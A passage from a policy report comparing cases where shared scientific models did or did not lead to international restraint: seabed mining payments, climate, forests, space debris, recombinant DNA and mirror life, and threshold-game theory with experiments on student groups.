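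The model's main output was the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's future income is worth what the project costs. The standard mine was worth $36 million at a discount rate of 16 per cent, lost $24 million at 20 per cent, and broke even at 18.14 per cent. If the price of nickel fell by a quarter, the return dropped to about 13 per cent, and a two-year delay between investment and production lowered it by about as much.

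Delegates could therefore see that the timing of a payment mattered as well as its size. In April 1979 the coordinator of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, asked for $60 million from each contractor, half on signing the contract and half when production began. A company that signs five years before production and expects an 18 per cent annual return must earn about $69 million to recover the first $30 million (30 × 1.18⁵). Under a charge on sales, the company would pay nothing until it started selling.

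### How the delegates came to trust it

The model's origins were not neutral. The library record for *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978) shows that Nyhart prepared it for an American government agency, and the mining consortia had commented on drafts. Doelling defended the model by saying that the team had worked out more than three-quarters of the cost estimates independently of the consortia. A better defence was that users could change almost any input. A delegate who suspected the Americans of understating the ore grade could enter a higher one and see how the results changed.

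James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation, described the episode in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981). Quaker and Methodist groups arranged informal seminars where delegates from rich and poor countries could question the MIT team. In the version that negotiation teachers usually tell, an Indian delegate reconsidered a demand for large early payments after seeing how they affected the rate of return, and the Americans, who had relied mostly on mining companies for information, conceded that a mine could afford some fee. Sebenius thought delegates also used the model as a respectable excuse for leaving positions they had defended in public, so some may have cited it without being persuaded by it.

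### Tommy Koh's arithmetic

Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group on finance. In his outline of the talks, he describes narrowing them from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts, and finally to four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. His April 1979 proposals, in the United Nations' *Segundo informe del Presidente del grupo de negociación 2* (1979), let each company choose between two ways of paying.

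| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Single system: charge on the value of the metals | 8% | 13.5% |
| Mixed system: charge on the value of the metals | 2% | 5% |
| Mixed system: share of the profits from mining | 45% | 65% |

Koh counted 35 per cent of a company's net proceeds as profits from mining, because much of the business was refining on land. In the MIT standard case, ignoring interest, the single system yields about $21 million a year at first. The mixed system yields almost as much, with about $5 million from the charge and $15 million from profits. If the price of nickel falls by a quarter, the single system yields $17 million and the mixed system $13 million. A company worried about prices would choose the mixed system, and the Authority would share the risk of low prices.

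Koh does not mention MIT in his report, but his figures fit the MIT model. He told delegates that he had lowered the first single charge from 8.5 to 8 per cent, and that this would cost the Authority only $13 million in all. In the model, half a per cent of the mine's sales over ten years is $12.9 million.

According to the same report, the Group of 77 proposed judging any scheme by whether it left a company a 15 per cent return after national taxes. Thailand's delegate asked the industrial countries whether they accepted Koh's calculated returns. They replied that the figures were correct but rested on assumptions that might never come true, and they declined to name a return of their own. Koh also made trades that could not be derived from a mining model. He raised from a third to a half the share of the Enterprise's first project that governments would finance with interest-free loans,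 hoping that the Group of 77 would make concessions on fees in exchange.

The 1982 convention kept the choice between two systems but lowered the single charge to 5 per cent at first and 12 per cent later. In the mixed system, the Authority's share of mining profits now rose from 35 to 70 per cent as the company's rate of return increased. The industrial countries had complained that flat rates ignored how profitable a mine was, and the Group of 77 had wanted an extra tax on high profits. The sliding scale met both demands, and the delegates no longer had to agree on which profit forecast was right.

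### Why the terms did not last

The financial bargain held among those who had made it. In April 1982, the Group of 77 asked for help in financing a second mine for the Enterprise. The Soviet Union and others refused because the conference had already settled such matters, according to the United Nations (1982). The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and the United States was among those voting against it.

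An audit that year by the GAO, which reviews American government programmes for Congress, found that the industry and others strongly opposed many of the mining provisions. The Reagan administration objected mainly to the powers of the new institutions. The convention limited seabed production and obliged companies to sell technology to the Enterprise. It did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Authority's council, and future amendments could bind the country without its consent. The MIT model had helped delegates settle the only part of the dispute that they could express in dollars, and Koh could not have met these other objections by lowering the charge on nickel.

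The cost estimates were changing too. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the fixed capital for a mine of the same size at about $1 billion in 1980 prices, against $493 million in the MIT standard case. Inflation explains part of the difference, but in the MIT model a rise of only 25 per cent in capital costs had lowered the return from 18 to 15 per cent.

Seabed mining then looked a long way off, which made compromise easier. The United Nations secretary-general began informal consultations in 1990. The International Seabed Authority (2022) has collected papers from these talks, including the "Boat Paper" of August 1993, a draft that prepared the way for an agreement in 1994. That agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It also cancelled nearly all of the payment terms that Koh's group had spent years calculating,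 before any company had paid under them. It replaced them with a general rule that payments should be fair to both sides and comparable with those for similar mining on land.

The Authority has since had to start the calculation again, with another MIT team. A paper from the International Seabed Authority (2022) uses a return of 17 to 18 per cent as the test of whether a mine is viable. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compared four recent models, which differed on the value of the nodules, the cost of refining and how quickly a mine would reach full production. These unknowns mattered far more than the exact royalty rate. The working group came to favour a charge of 2 per cent for five years and then 5 to 9 per cent, depending on the value of the ore. According to DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020), some of those involved worried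 that MIT had overvalued certain metals.

In March 2026 governments were still negotiating the mining regulations. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) argue that a moratorium is necessary because international law forbids seabed mining until scientists can show that it would leave biodiversity and ocean health adequately protected. The MIT model of 1978 could not have helped to show this, because its cost categories covered the disposal of waste on land but not damage to the seabed.

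## Where has shared science produced only voluntary rules, or too little?

Governments have accepted since the 1990s that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but their latest climate treaty lets each country choose its own limit on emissions. Six space agencies separately modelled orbiting debris and all found that it would keep increasing, but the international rules on debris are only guidelines. Biologists, however, have twice agreed to hold back from a line of research when nobody knew how dangerous it was.

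### Climate: firmer findings, looser limits

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, stated that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. It calculated that countries would have to cut emissions by more than 60 per cent at once to hold carbon dioxide at its existing concentration. John Hoffman had made much the same calculation for CFC-11 at Leesburg four years earlier and got 85 per cent. In the 25 years after the 1990 report, the panel became more confident, and governments reached three main agreements.

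| IPCC finding | Next agreement | Limit on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990: emissions will cause warming, but clear detection may take a decade or more | Framework convention, 1992 | Industrialised countries aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000, without a binding duty |
| 1995: the evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |
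| 2013: humans are extremely likely to be the main cause of warming since 1950 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it |

The Paris Agreement has the loosest limits, even though the science behind it is the firmest. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, required cuts only from industrialised countries. In July 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that left developing countries without limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because it let each government set its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

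Ignorance of the science doesn't explain the weakness of climate agreements, since government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. Oil exporters have approved the same findings as low-lying islands. This approval process is one reason some people want a similar body for AI. The panel's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1990 and 2013, which left room for argument about how bad the warming would be. But the ozone forecasts had changed far more.

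Climate models let governments estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given amount of warming, but governments have never agreed how to share out that total. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes according to the IPCC's 2021 report. If governments wanted to allow only another 0.2°C, the world could emit about 440 billion tonnes more, or 11 years' worth at 40 billion tonnes a year. A larger share for one country would leave less for the others, and the largest past emitters would have to argue about whether their past emissions count.

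The main difference from ozone is cost. A few companies made CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Nearly every firm and household burns them, and some governments depend on the revenue from selling them. For such a government, C in the inequality from the start of the report is very large, and a better estimate of D will probably not change its decision. Governments have found targets easier to accept where C has fallen, as it did for electricity when solar power became more than 80 per cent cheaper in the 2010s.

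### Forests: harm that stays at home?

In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, Grundmann compared ozone with climate to draw lessons for forestry, and treated national interests and sovereignty as no less important than knowledge about a shared good. Sovereignty is a particular difficulty with forests because they lie within national borders. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, several industrialised countries wanted a forest convention, and Malaysia and India led the opposition. The delegates instead adopted a statement of principles whose title calls it non-legally binding. Further talks produced another non-binding text in 2007.

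The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compared this failure with the ozone treaty in a 2003 article. He distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a problem: its extent, its causes, and its consequences across borders. Forest negotiators had reasonably good figures on how much forest was disappearing and a fair idea of why, but they lacked reliable knowledge of how deforestation in one country affected people in others. The ozone negotiators of 1987 were unsure how much ozone had been lost but sure that its loss would harm every country. Dimitrov concluded that knowledge of cross-border harm is the kind that matters, because without it a government cannot work out what it would gain from a treaty.

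His explanation is useful because it distinguishes between kinds of scientific knowledge. A government can know a great deal about a problem and still have no reason to pay another government to stop causing it. However, with only two cases, he could not easily separate the effect of missing knowledge from the economic cost of an agreement. Timber and farmland are worth a lot to the countries that would have had to give them up, and those countries resented being told to keep their forests by others that had cleared their own. Scientists have since measured the carbon dioxide released by forest clearance, a cross-border harm, fairly well, but there is still no forest convention. In Glasgow in 2021, more than 140 countries promised to end forest loss by 2030, but that promise was not binding either.

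### Debris that makes more debris

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA predicted that satellites would collide and that the fragments would hit other satellites, so debris could multiply even without new launches. The number of possible collisions grows with the square of the number of objects in orbit, because it depends on the number of pairs. Drag from the upper atmosphere removes only a roughly fixed share of the objects each year.

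Suppose, for illustration, that any two objects in a band of orbits have a 1 in 20 million chance of colliding in a given year, that each collision leaves 500 fragments, and that drag removes 2 per cent of the objects annually. With 1,000 objects there are about 500,000 pairs, so collisions add an average of 12.5 fragments a year and drag removes 20 objects. With 2,000 objects there are about 2 million pairs, so collisions add 50 fragments and drag removes 40 objects. Above 1,600 objects, collisions add fragments faster than drag removes objects. This calculation overstates how fast debris grows, because it gives fragments the same chance of being hit as whole satellites. Real debris grows over decades and centuries, and nobody would notice the day it crossed the threshold.

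The space agencies of the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) in 1993, and China and India later joined. Its 2002 guidelines advise operators to avoid break-ups and to get dead satellites and rocket stages out of low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometres, within 25 years. Six members, the American, European, British, Italian, Indian and Japanese agencies, then tested whether that would be enough. *Stability of the Future LEO Environment*, by Liou, Anilkumar and colleagues, describes the exercise, a model comparison much like the one at Würzburg. Each agency ran its own model 200 years forward, starting from the same 2009 list of objects and assuming that launches would repeat the pattern of 2001 to 2009.

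The teams assumed, optimistically, that 90 per cent of satellites and rocket stages would obey the 25-year rule and that nothing would explode. Debris still increased in 87 per cent of the 725 runs, and by about 30 per cent on average across all of them. The average increase was 19 per cent in the Indian model and 36 per cent in the Japanese one. Catastrophic collisions occurred every five to nine years in the models. As at Würzburg, the agreement between the models had a weakness, because all six teams used the same NASA formula for the fragments that a collision leaves. The teams also assumed that satellites would not manoeuvre to avoid collisions, which made their forecasts more pessimistic. The IADC (2013) presented the results to the United Nations space committee in February 2013.

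So diplomats had several models, run by agencies from three continents, that gave the same general result. The researchers recommended considering the removal of old debris as well as full compliance with the rule, but no treaty followed. China and Russia ran no model in the study, but both belonged to the IADC and could easily have known the risk. China had nevertheless blown up one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, in a weapons test in January 2007, adding to the densest belt of debris. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021. Five months later the United States unilaterally promised to stop testing missiles against satellites, though it had already shown that it could hit one.

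Compliance with the 25-year rule has improved, but many satellites comply without doing anything. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's yearly survey, covers satellites that have ended their missions in low orbit since 2020. Among those under a tonne, between 86 and 99 per cent, depending on size, flew in orbits from which they would fall within 25 years anyway. Among heavier ones, only 57 per cent were due to leave in time. For satellites that had to act to comply, success rates over the past decade ranged from 5 to 85 per cent and trended upward. Operators now bring down more than 65 per cent of rocket stages under control, up from 10 per cent a decade ago.

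Much of this would have happened without the guideline. Companies with large constellations prefer low orbits, partly because signals travel a shorter distance, and satellites there soon fall out of orbit by themselves. Those companies have also launched far more satellites than the modellers assumed. ESA expects debris to keep increasing even if nobody launches anything again. It estimates that, if present trends continue, the long-term risk will be four times the level it regards as a first target for sustainability.

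Voluntary rules can fail because the owner of a dead satellite pays to remove it, while other operators get most of the benefit. Suppose that bringing the satellite down costs its owner $2 million and spares 50 operators, including the owner, $10 million of damage, shared equally. The owner gets back only $200,000, so it can accept every figure in the model and still leave the satellite in orbit. A regulator that can refuse a licence changes this calculation, and some of the guidance has become binding in that way. ESA cut the de-orbit limit for its own missions to five years in 2023. The American regulator also set a five-year limit for satellites it licenses, according to Advanced Television's *ESA: Satellite operators are breaking de-orbit rules*. An operator licensed elsewhere may still face the old limit or none.

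### Stopping first and measuring afterwards

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. No one had been harmed, and there was no model to estimate how likely harm was. As far as anybody knows, laboratories complied.

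The pause lasted about seven months. At Asilomar in February 1975, some 140 scientists, including several from the Soviet Union, replaced it with a scale on which riskier experiments required stricter containment and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the United States National Institutes of Health turned the scale into guidelines, binding on the laboratories it funded. Researchers then tested the risks and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* did poorly in the human gut. When they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, infection was much rarer than with the virus itself. From the late 1970s the institutes relaxed the rules in stages.

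Here scientists restricted their work before they agreed on the facts, and loosened the restrictions once they agreed. They also acted out of self-interest, since lawyers at Asilomar warned them about liability and many feared that politicians would legislate if they did nothing. They gave up little, because the restrictions delayed work by only a few months in a small number of laboratories. The restrictions did not stop governments that worked in secret. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but in the years around Asilomar it was building up a hidden programme that would use the same techniques to make weapons.

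### Mirror bacteria

The recent warning about mirror life goes further, calling for a stop with no date for starting again. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise molecules by shape, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the fear that they would fail to recognise such a cell. The cell could then infect people, animals and crops, and spread in the wild. A lack of mirror-image food would not necessarily stop it, since some bacteria live on simple substances, such as carbon dioxide, that have no handedness.

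In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries set out this case in *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several of them had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* records two US government grants in 2019 for research that aimed to build mirror cells.

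A good many bodies have since supported the warning.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 people sign a statement against creating mirror life, at a meeting held to mark 50 years since Asilomar |
| September 2025 | Germany's biological safety commission endorses the recommendations in *Science* |
| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee recommends a precautionary moratorium |
| March 2026 | The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers call for a global forum to define "red lines" |

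The news site ECOticias reports the statement and the UNESCO recommendation, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports the German decision. The advisers' brief is *Mirror Life*, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board published on 9 March. None of these steps binds a government. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders as a way towards stronger government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised the United States to start on laws and treaties at the same time because they take so long. Other proposals would use the Biological Weapons Convention, or limit the length of mirror DNA that companies may make.

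The scientists who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. This is limited evidence of restraint, because WHO puts the ability to make one at least a decade away, and even a laboratory that ignored the warning would not have made one yet. The steps leading to a mirror bacterium are a harder test. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) describes a dispute over the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some scientists want to ban it as too close to a living cell, while others want to use it to make mirror proteins, which last longer in the body and could be good drugs.

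Not everyone accepts the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told the magazine that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should work. WHO says only a few would. Researchers can safely settle parts of this dispute by testing immune cells and antibiotics against mirror molecules. They cannot test the organism itself under containment, as their predecessors did after Asilomar, because they have promised not to make it. Advisers at a British government meeting in January 2025 accepted that many of the risks would remain unknown unless somebody made it.

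### Why so little agreement can be enough

The climate and debris cases show that accepted facts are not enough to produce restraint, and the two biological cases suggest that some kinds of restraint don't require them. The same inequality explains both findings. A government or laboratory should hold back when the probability of harm (p) times the size of the harm (D) exceeds the cost of holding back (C), that is, when p > C ÷ D. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria would cost $10 million in lost research and that the harm, if it came, would be $10 trillion. Any probability above one in a million would then justify holding back. An alarmed biologist who puts the probability at one in ten and a sceptic who puts it at one in ten thousand should therefore both hold back, even though their estimates differ a thousandfold.

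If the cost were $100 billion, the dividing line would be one in a hundred, between their two estimates. They would then have to settle the science before agreeing on what to do. Climate negotiators have always faced costs at least that large. Mirror biologists would face costs closer to that scale if drug companies came to depend on mirror proteins and a mirror bacterium were the cheapest way to make them. WHO thinks chemists can make enough of the proteins without one.

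## What conditions made a shared model persuasive?

A laboratory considering whether to make a mirror bacterium can decide on its own by weighing the possible harm against what it would give up by not making it. In most of the other cases, one country's restraint achieved little unless others joined, so each government also had to predict what the rest would do. A shared scientific model can help with that prediction, but game theory and laboratory experiments suggest it has to be precise about the right thing. The historical cases suggest that even a good model seldom led to binding limits unless restraint required a tolerable sacrifice and a fairly small number of countries or companies could bring it about.

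### The threshold game

The economist Scott Barrett has studied negotiations over damage that becomes catastrophic beyond a threshold. In a simplified version of his model, each of N states chooses how many units of restraint to supply, such as tonnes of a pollutant it does not emit. Each unit costs that state c and brings every state a small benefit, b. If the total falls short of the threshold, T, every state also loses X. Because b is smaller than c, no state would supply any restraint if there were no threshold.

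Suppose all the other states supply an equal share, T/N. A state that drops out saves (c − b) × T/N, but the total then falls short and it loses X. It does better to stay in if

X ≥ (c − b) × T/N

With N = 10, c = 1, b = 0.05, X = 15 and T = 150, each state's share is 15 units. A state that drops out saves 14.25 but loses 15, so full restraint holds, though narrowly, without inspectors or penalties. Doing nothing is also stable, because no state would provide all 150 units alone. The states need only agree on which of the two outcomes to aim for, and Barrett (2013) argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that treaties are very good at this.

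Now suppose scientists can say only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width W, with every value equally likely. To be safe, the states must supply enough for the top of the range. A state that supplies one unit less than its share saves c − b and raises the risk of catastrophe by 1/W, which costs it X/W on average. Full restraint therefore also requires

W ≤ X / (c − b)

In the example, the widest tolerable range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 (W = 10), holding back one unit saves a state 0.95 but adds a 10 per cent risk of losing 15, an average loss of 1.5, so no state gains by doing it. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200 (W = 100), holding back one unit still saves 0.95 but adds only a 1 per cent risk, an average loss of 0.15. Each state gains by holding back one unit, then another, until it supplies nothing. Yet each unit near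 the top of the range costs 1 and is worth 2 to the ten states together (0.5 in ordinary benefits and 1.5 in reduced risk).

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not make agreement harder. A state that expects to lose between 10 and 20 makes the same calculation as one that expects to lose exactly 15, if it cares only about the average. In this theory, scientists therefore help negotiators more by locating the threshold than by refining their estimates of the damage beyond it.

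Even a narrow range may not be enough. The example assumes that the range has a definite top, at which the states can be sure they are safe, but scientists can seldom promise that. Barrett found that coordination normally collapses under most other patterns of uncertainty, in which the risk shrinks gradually and never reaches zero.

### Trying it on students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each chip a student bought paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15.

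The cheap chips made dropping out less tempting than in the example above. With a threshold of 150, a player who bought nothing saved €5.25 rather than €14.25. The widest tolerable range was still 15.8, because the last chip in a player's fair share always cost €1.

Players first proposed a non-binding target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of their own, then bought their chips. Talking matters in this game. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by other researchers in which only half the groups reached a known threshold, mainly, he thinks, because the players could not communicate.

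With a known threshold of 150, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. When only the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when only the threshold was uncertain, ranging from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. When both were uncertain, seven groups had no chance and the other three had chances of between 9 and 20 per cent. A computerised spinning wheel then picked the thresholds, and all four groups that had some chance failed to avoid catastrophe.

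The groups that did not know the threshold chose higher targets but bought fewer chips. On average they proposed 166 chips and bought 77, and they mostly broke their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where governments agreed on a 2°C limit and then pledged cuts too small to meet it.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reported results for ranges in between. The results in the first and last rows below match those of 2012, apparently because they come from the same groups.

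| Threshold | W | Does theory predict restraint? | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between W = 10 and W = 20, as the theory predicts. At W = 10, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of not crossing the threshold. At W = 20, every group crossed it.

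### From students to states

The effect is weaker when people play repeatedly and can see what others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Western Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. With a known threshold of $120, 90 per cent of groups avoided catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average group had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding it. The difference from Magdeburg is partly because this range starts at zero, so every dollar contributed improved a group's chances, whereas the Magdeburg groups got no protection from their first 100 chips.

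Some of the Australian groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132. Their average chance of being safe was 61 per cent, but with only ten groups the improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this required just $22 from each player, $2 more than it took to reach the middle of the range.

These players were students on an equal footing, with small sums at stake, and they all believed the odds they were given. Governments differ in wealth and vulnerability, answer to voters and industries, and can reward or punish one another in other negotiations. They also dispute the odds, and can hire experts to argue that the threshold is lower. The experiments show that uncertainty about a threshold can be enough to undo cooperation, but they don't establish how narrow the range of uncertainty must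 be for governments to cooperate.

The width of the range, W, can be as large as X / (c − b), so a catastrophe ten times as harmful makes a range ten times as wide tolerable. Very rough science may therefore be good enough when the danger is enormous and restraint requires little sacrifice.

The theory also doesn't quite fit the history, because none of the treaties on ozone, acid rain or nuclear tests relied on fear of a single catastrophic threshold. Sagan proposed such a threshold for nuclear winter, but the 1985 American review's range for the smoke from a major war extended well below and well above his figure. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that treaty designers can create the missing incentive. The ozone treaty did so by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The MARPOL convention, which limits oil pollution from tankers, did so with a technical standard that became more worthwhile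 for each country as others adopted it.

### When ignorance helps

Some theorists think uncertainty can make agreement easier. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, which gives them a reason to choose fair rules. The political scientist Oran Young made a similar argument about environmental treaties. A state that cannot tell whether it will win or lose under a rule has a reason to want a rule it could accept either way.

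Suppose pollution drifts between two countries and nobody knows which way the wind carries it. One of them will suffer $100 million of damage and the other none, and each can stop its own pollution for $20 million. Each country's expected loss is $50 million, so both gain from a treaty that requires both to clean up. If a model then shows which country is upwind, that country would get nothing for its $20 million and would refuse to pay unless its neighbour compensated it.

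Haas's account of officials who do not yet know their own interests supports the same conclusion. Dunlop (2011) explains in *Epistemic Communities* that policymaking in such cases becomes a matter of learning rather than bargaining.

The evidence that governments agree more easily when they don't know who will gain and who will pay is mixed. Delegates at the law of the sea conference agreed on a sliding scale of payments partly because nobody knew how profitable a seabed mine would be. But everyone could guess which countries would own the mines, and the agreement did not last. Acid rain fits the argument less well. The RAINS model drew on a table showing where each country's sulphur landed, which removed that ignorance, and governments then agreed on stricter limits than before. Upwind countries had other reasons to accept the limits, including cheaper gas, so this one case does not refute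 the argument, but it shows that governments can agree after learning who gains and who pays.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different unknowns. A state has a reason to insure itself when it does not know who will be hurt. But if the threshold is unknown, it can also believe that doing slightly less will not matter. Research would therefore help most if it located the threshold before identifying the victims, but scientists cannot control which they discover first.

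### Relevant, credible and fair

In the threshold game, every player believes the scientists, but real governments have to decide whether to believe them. The most influential account of how they decide is *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study by Harvard researchers of American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. It found that information has to seem relevant, credible and fair to several audiences at once, and that being strong on two of these qualities does not make up for being very weak on the third.

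The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance. It addressed questions that interested scientists, but the governments in the biodiversity convention had different questions and largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process was unfair because too few of their scientists took part. Most officials cannot check the science, so they judge its credibility by who took part, whether parties with a stake in the result could influence it, and whether the same organisation has been right before.

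The group published the argument again in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). That paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. The cases came mostly from farming, water and the environment, where the people using the information were seldom military rivals.

The ozone talks show the effect of credibility when much else stayed the same. In February 1987, American officials presented forecasts that other delegations could not check. The dispute largely ended after the model comparison at Würzburg in April. The subject was just as relevant in February, but by April the other delegations were better able to trust the results.

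People tend to describe a report that persuaded them as relevant, credible and fair, so these three qualities are easy to find after the event. A proper test would measure all three before anyone knew the outcome. The qualities also explain why a government accepts a finding better than they explain what it does next. IPCC reports, for example, now do fairly well on all three, yet emissions have kept rising.

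### What makes a network of experts strong

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that researchers should have asked how strong an epistemic community was, rather than whether one existed. In her view, a network's strength depends largely on its cohesion and professionalism, and its members need not be scientists. She suggests judging it by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. Small informal meetings matter a lot. For example, she found that when governments order senior European Union military officials to oppose an existing consensus, the officials often skip the meeting and send deputies to read out the instructions.

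The seismologists' experience gives her idea some support. Those who clashed in Geneva in 1959 were highly trained but had met as a group only once before. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, worked together for twenty years and produced a design that diplomats used. Relations between the superpowers also improved over those years, so cohesion was not the only difference.

A cohesive network of experts on one side of a dispute can make the dispute worse. Dunlop describes how European and American experts interpreted the same evidence on livestock growth hormones differently, and how each side's interpretation served to justify its own policy. She also cites a survey of American and European nuclear scientists, which found that their policy preferences varied with their political values and country. Cohesive groups of experts can also be wrong. The modellers at Würzburg worked well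 together and used mostly the same chemistry, but they had all missed the reactions that caused the ozone hole.

Cross presents the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test, but few have done so. Dunlop found 638 works citing Haas's 1992 article, but most used "epistemic community" loosely to mean any group of experts who give advice. Hardly any checked whether the group shared the beliefs that define such a community.

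Cross summarises earlier studies, which found that experts persuade more easily when they can reach the most senior decision-makers, when they shape the start of a debate rather than the final decision, and when they have respected numerical data about a natural system. Many of those studies also listed uncertainty as a helpful condition. Cross doubts that it predicts much, because governments are uncertain about almost everything almost all the time, and because experts can also gain influence by removing uncertainty. In the 1890s, for example, scientists agreed that a microbe, not foul air, caused cholera, and governments could then adopt international sanitary rules for the first time.

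### The cases side by side

The table gives scores for thirteen episodes on seven conditions at the time governments or scientists made the main decision. "Substitute" includes doing without something with little loss, and a dash means the condition does not apply. The scores are judgements, and a specialist might well change several of them.

| Case | Agreed mechanism | Observed damage | Rivals could reproduce results | Common measure | Verification | Affordable substitute | Few key actors | Result |
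|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Acid rain, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Binding treaty |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1990 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Underground tests, 1958–63 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No limit |
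| All nuclear tests, 1996 | Yes | No | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | No | Treaty not in force |
| Nuclear winter | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No limit based on it |
| Seabed payments, 1982 | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | Terms never applied |
| Climate, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Self-chosen targets |
| Forests, 1992 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Non-binding text |
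| Space debris | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Guidelines |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary pause, kept |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, untested |

Four episodes ended in binding limits that took effect. In all four, the parties agreed on the mechanism involved, and rivals could reproduce the results. Three also had a common measure, which the fourth, the 1963 treaty, did not need because it banned atmospheric tests outright. A shared model contributes most directly to these three conditions, and they seem nearly necessary for a treaty that sets numerical limits.

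These conditions are not sufficient, since climate and space debris meet them too. Climate and acid rain have the same scores in the first five columns and differ only in the last two. European governments could cut sulphur by burning gas or removing it from chimney smoke, and a few dozen of them were enough for an agreement. Dealing with climate change means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and an agreement needs nearly every large economy.

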